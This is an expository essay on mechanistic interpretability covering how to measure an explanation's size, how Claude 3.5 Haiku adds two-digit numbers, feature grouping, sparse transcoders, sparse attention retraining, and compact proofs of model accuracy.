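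*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two measures of an explanation's size. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, and conciseness is the length of its description in bits. Counting a circuit's nodes measures parsimony, which ignores whether the nodes are alike. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a kind of part and 20 bits to say where each part goes. A circuit of 50 parts, all different, takes 51,000 bits to describe, while a circuit of 500 parts of five kinds takes 15,000. The paper cites earlier work on SAEs in which replacing the count of active features with description length helped to avoid splitting features too finely.

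Human understanding seems to require something small. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) attributes people's taste for simplicity to the social need to demonstrate understanding to others and pass it on. This limits how much an explanation can present at once, but a reader can learn a complicated system a piece at a time, so the network being explained can still use many parts.

### The comparison with an operating system

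Gibson makes this argument with operating systems. An operating system may use thousands of parts to complete a single task, but people understand operating systems well because the total number of parts is small enough to learn. They can then see each task as a combination of familiar parts. On this view, researchers should try to minimise the number of parts needed to describe the whole network. Minimising the number used on each input is a different goal, which mainly helps to give a short explanation of what the network does on that input.

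Research on circuits has done little to identify components that many tasks share. One exception is induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and which networks reuse for many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research poorly on unification, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and don't favour explanations that share components between related tasks. They wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle without learning how the species evolved or interact.

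One objection to the comparison is that people designed operating systems to be understandable. Programmers give each part a defined job and restrict how it exchanges data with the others, so people can learn what it does without studying the rest. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to be organized this way. Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, and the features that researchers use instead may be too numerous to learn. Spending one minute on each of the 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 57 years without a break.

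There may also be no short description to find. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) argues that a network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of Go, and that a network with a broad range of human-level skills should be even harder to compress. Engineers can shrink large networks, but people don't find the smaller versions any easier to understand. This is a strong argument against a short account of an entire language model, but it applies less to single behaviours, some of which may be much simpler than Go.

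Parts can also interact, so knowing what each one does alone may not reveal what they do together. If a computation uses 1,000 parts, there are 499,500 pairs that could interact. GPT-2 small's backup name movers are a mild example, since their contribution depends on what the main name movers are doing. Gibson's comparison shows that a system can use many parts and still be understandable, but it doesn't show that this is true of language models. The best evidence that it is sometimes true of them comes from arithmetic.

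### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Several routes run in parallel, some of which work out the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. A rough estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Haiku doesn't add the digits from right to left and carry the one, as children learn to do.

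| Type of feature | Last-digit route | Rough-size route |
|---|---|---|
| Operand (responds to one of the numbers) | a number ending in 9 | a number near 57 |
| Lookup table (responds to a combination) | one number ends in 6, the other in 9 | one number is near 36, the other near 60 |
| Sum (responds to the result) | the sum ends in 5 | the sum is near 92 |

The middle row is there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Let $p(a,b)$ be the total for the problem $a+b$, measured so that the feature is active when $p$ is above zero. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, $p(a,b)$ is something that depends on $a$ plus something that depends on $b$, and so

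$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum isn't 5. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step. The model first needs features for particular combinations, and a sum feature can then take input from the features whose combinations give the same result.

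Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route collapsed, the size route stayed mostly intact, and Haiku output 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, doing this to the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6+6, but Haiku output 91. The routes are therefore largely separate, as the graph implies, but the explanation doesn't fully predict what happens when one of them fails.

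A graph for one addition problem shows little about others, so the team plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot is a grid with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. For these problems, the plot completely describes when the feature is active.

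They then examined the connections that stay the same on every prompt. The fixed weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where the sum is everything that $s$ writes to the residual stream before $t$ reads it, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and the brackets measure how well the two line up. The trouble is that nearly every pair of features has some such weight, including pairs that are never active together. In the 18-layer research model, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game had no clear link to games.

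For addition, Ameisen and colleagues removed most of this interference by keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense and followed the same pattern as the graph for 36+59, in which operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, which combine into more precise sum features. Different problems activate different features, but the wiring pattern is the same for all of them.

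This is close to what Gibson describes. In the 18-layer model, which adds in a similar way, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition, yet a reader can follow the computation because the features come in a few types with a regular arrangement. Some parts also have uses outside arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic found Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

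The fixed weights cover only direct routes along the residual stream, so the account leaves out how attention brings the two numbers together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that features may not give the most compact description. Other researchers have described addition in language models using a small number of repeating patterns, much like the positions of hands on a clock.

### Why addition was a favourable case

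Addition is more convenient to study than most behaviours. The researchers could list every problem and knew the right answers. Two numbers were enough to describe an input, so one grid could show every problem a feature responds to. Restricting the inputs to addition also gave them a simple way to discard irrelevant connections.

Even so, they made many mistakes when they labelled the features from example texts alone, which is how researchers label most features. They labelled the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5 because of what came next in the examples, confusing an intermediate step with its result. They also had trouble distinguishing rough-size features that differed in precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, and it was hard to tell whether this was real or those inputs were just common in the data.

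The grids exposed these errors, but there is no equivalent grid for deciding whether a request is harmful. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much worse for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusals. If so, many-part computations are hard to explain partly because it is hard to find out what each part does, and a smaller circuit would have the same problem with fewer features to label.

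### Grouping parts into larger units

One way to simplify a large graph is to merge nodes that have similar roles into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter of "digital" matters for the acronym, so the three features become one supernode.

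The differences between the three could matter on another prompt, where perhaps only one of them is active. This makes it hard to check whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to the next. A group can also include features that respond mainly to something else. The group for "Michael Jordan", for example, has one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

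Grouping also makes tests less exact. If one feature in a group adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 1, suppressing both lowers the score by 4. This appears to confirm that the group promotes the answer, but it hides the second feature's opposite effect. The simplified diagrams also omit features that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as those for "this is a math problem". The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the output the parts shown account for.

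### Learning sparse connections

Instead of simplifying the graph afterwards, researchers can train the stand-in for the model to have fewer connections. In an ordinary cross-layer transcoder, each feature gets small inputs from a long tail of earlier features, and together these can have a large effect. A sparsely connected transcoder learns which connections to keep. If $F_u$ is the activity of an earlier group of features and $V$ holds the fixed weights, the activity of a later group is roughly

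$$F_d = \sigma\Big( \sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\, F_u \Big)$$

where $M$ contains a 1 for each connection to keep and a 0 for each one to drop, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. $M$ is the same for every input. An attribution graph, by contrast, drops different connections on each prompt. A short permanent list of connections is also closer to the restricted data exchange that makes operating systems understandable.

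An early test used Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers. In the version whose features the developer examined, a typical feature had about 100 connections. Many features and connections made sense, but one feature had no recognisable meaning. Errors grew as the number of connections fell, and built up from layer to layer. Many features were never active, as in transcoders trained the usual way, but even more stayed inactive when the stand-in ran on its sparse connections alone. The developer expects connections to become much easier to read only when a feature has fewer than about 20.

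Narrow features may be a deeper obstacle. If a transcoder has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to animals may need hundreds of connections. The method also takes attention patterns from the original model, which is one of the main gaps in attribution graphs too. The test therefore doesn't show whether a language model's computations have a sparse description of this kind.

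### Retraining the network to be sparse

A more drastic response is to change the network. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models to use fewer attention links, through which a head moves information from one position to another. They gave each link a gate whose probability of opening depends on the query and key vectors. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error below a set limit.

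Only 0.22% of the links stayed active in GPT-2 small and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, an open language model. The target error was slightly above the original, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. At OLMo's target, the typical probability of the right next token is about 4% lower than before, which is a small sacrifice if the network becomes easier to understand.

Circuits were smaller in the retrained models. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the retrained model to account for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks, including IOI, the retrained models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads, and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer attention links. Attribution graphs also became easier to complete. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", most of the influence of "large" on the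 answer "small" passed through five heads in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the team could trace what made them attend where they did.

But retraining changed the network these circuits belong to. When Draye and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by importance on IOI and on choosing a later year, the top heads before and after retraining overlapped by only 40 to 50%. On ordinary text, the active links in each retrained head overlapped with the strongest links in the same head before retraining by 5 to 10%, not far above the 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. They write that they never intended to preserve the original circuits and that the method's purpose is to reorganise the computation.

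In a toy experiment, the same team trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention links. Both got the sums right, but they worked differently. The ordinary one spread information over all the positions, while the sparse one attended to the matching digits of the two numbers and then, if necessary, to the carry. The sparse model's approach is the schoolbook method, which would be a bad description of how Haiku adds.

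Therefore, neither retraining a model nor training one with sparse weights from the start can explain a model that is already in use. Retraining could still be worthwhile if developers replaced the original with the sparse model, because the explanation would then apply to the model people rely on. Retraining OLMo-7B took 14 days on one GPU, so it is feasible for models of that size.

### Judging an explanation by the proof it supports

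All these methods need a standard for deciding whether an explanation is good enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning the explanation into a mathematical proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should guarantee a higher accuracy with a proof of the same length, or the same accuracy with a shorter proof.

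They tried this on 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, whose task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, and copies what it attends to. Each proof is mostly a calculation on the model's weights, so they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations.

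| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| The division of the model into three routes | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| The explanation of how the head attends and copies | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

Checking all 16.8 million inputs gives the model's exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model works. It treats the model as a list of 64 scores for each input, about a billion values in all. The shortest proof in the table needs 67 million times fewer operations, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy because the explanation it relies on isn't exactly true of the model.

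A computation does well by this standard if it is regular, however many of its parts are active on an input. The head has an attention score for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, but a proof can replace nearly all of that detail with the rule that larger numbers get more attention. Proofs of the same length also tended to give higher guarantees for models that followed the rule more closely.

A proof also can't ignore a part because it seems unimportant. In these models, the direct route from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing, but the proof still has to show that it doesn't change the answer. One type of proof guaranteed 63% accuracy with a careful estimate of this route's largest possible effect, but only 0.0003% with a cruder estimate, although the proof was about as long. Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that gives everything unexplained its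 most harmful values. Unlike an adversarial ablation, which searches for such values, a proof has to cover all of them.

This makes proofs difficult for computations with many small, irregular contributions. These usually cancel out in large part, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way unless there is a reason they can't. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny models. When they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was large enough to make the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

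A proof can therefore handle a computation with many parts if the parts follow a rule, as they do in the odd-number network, but not if the computation's reliability depends on noise cancelling out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, though nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of the typical case might have to replace worst-case guarantees. Haiku's addition would be a demanding test, because running all 10,000 problems shows its exact accuracy, and an explanation would have to give a good guarantee with less computation.
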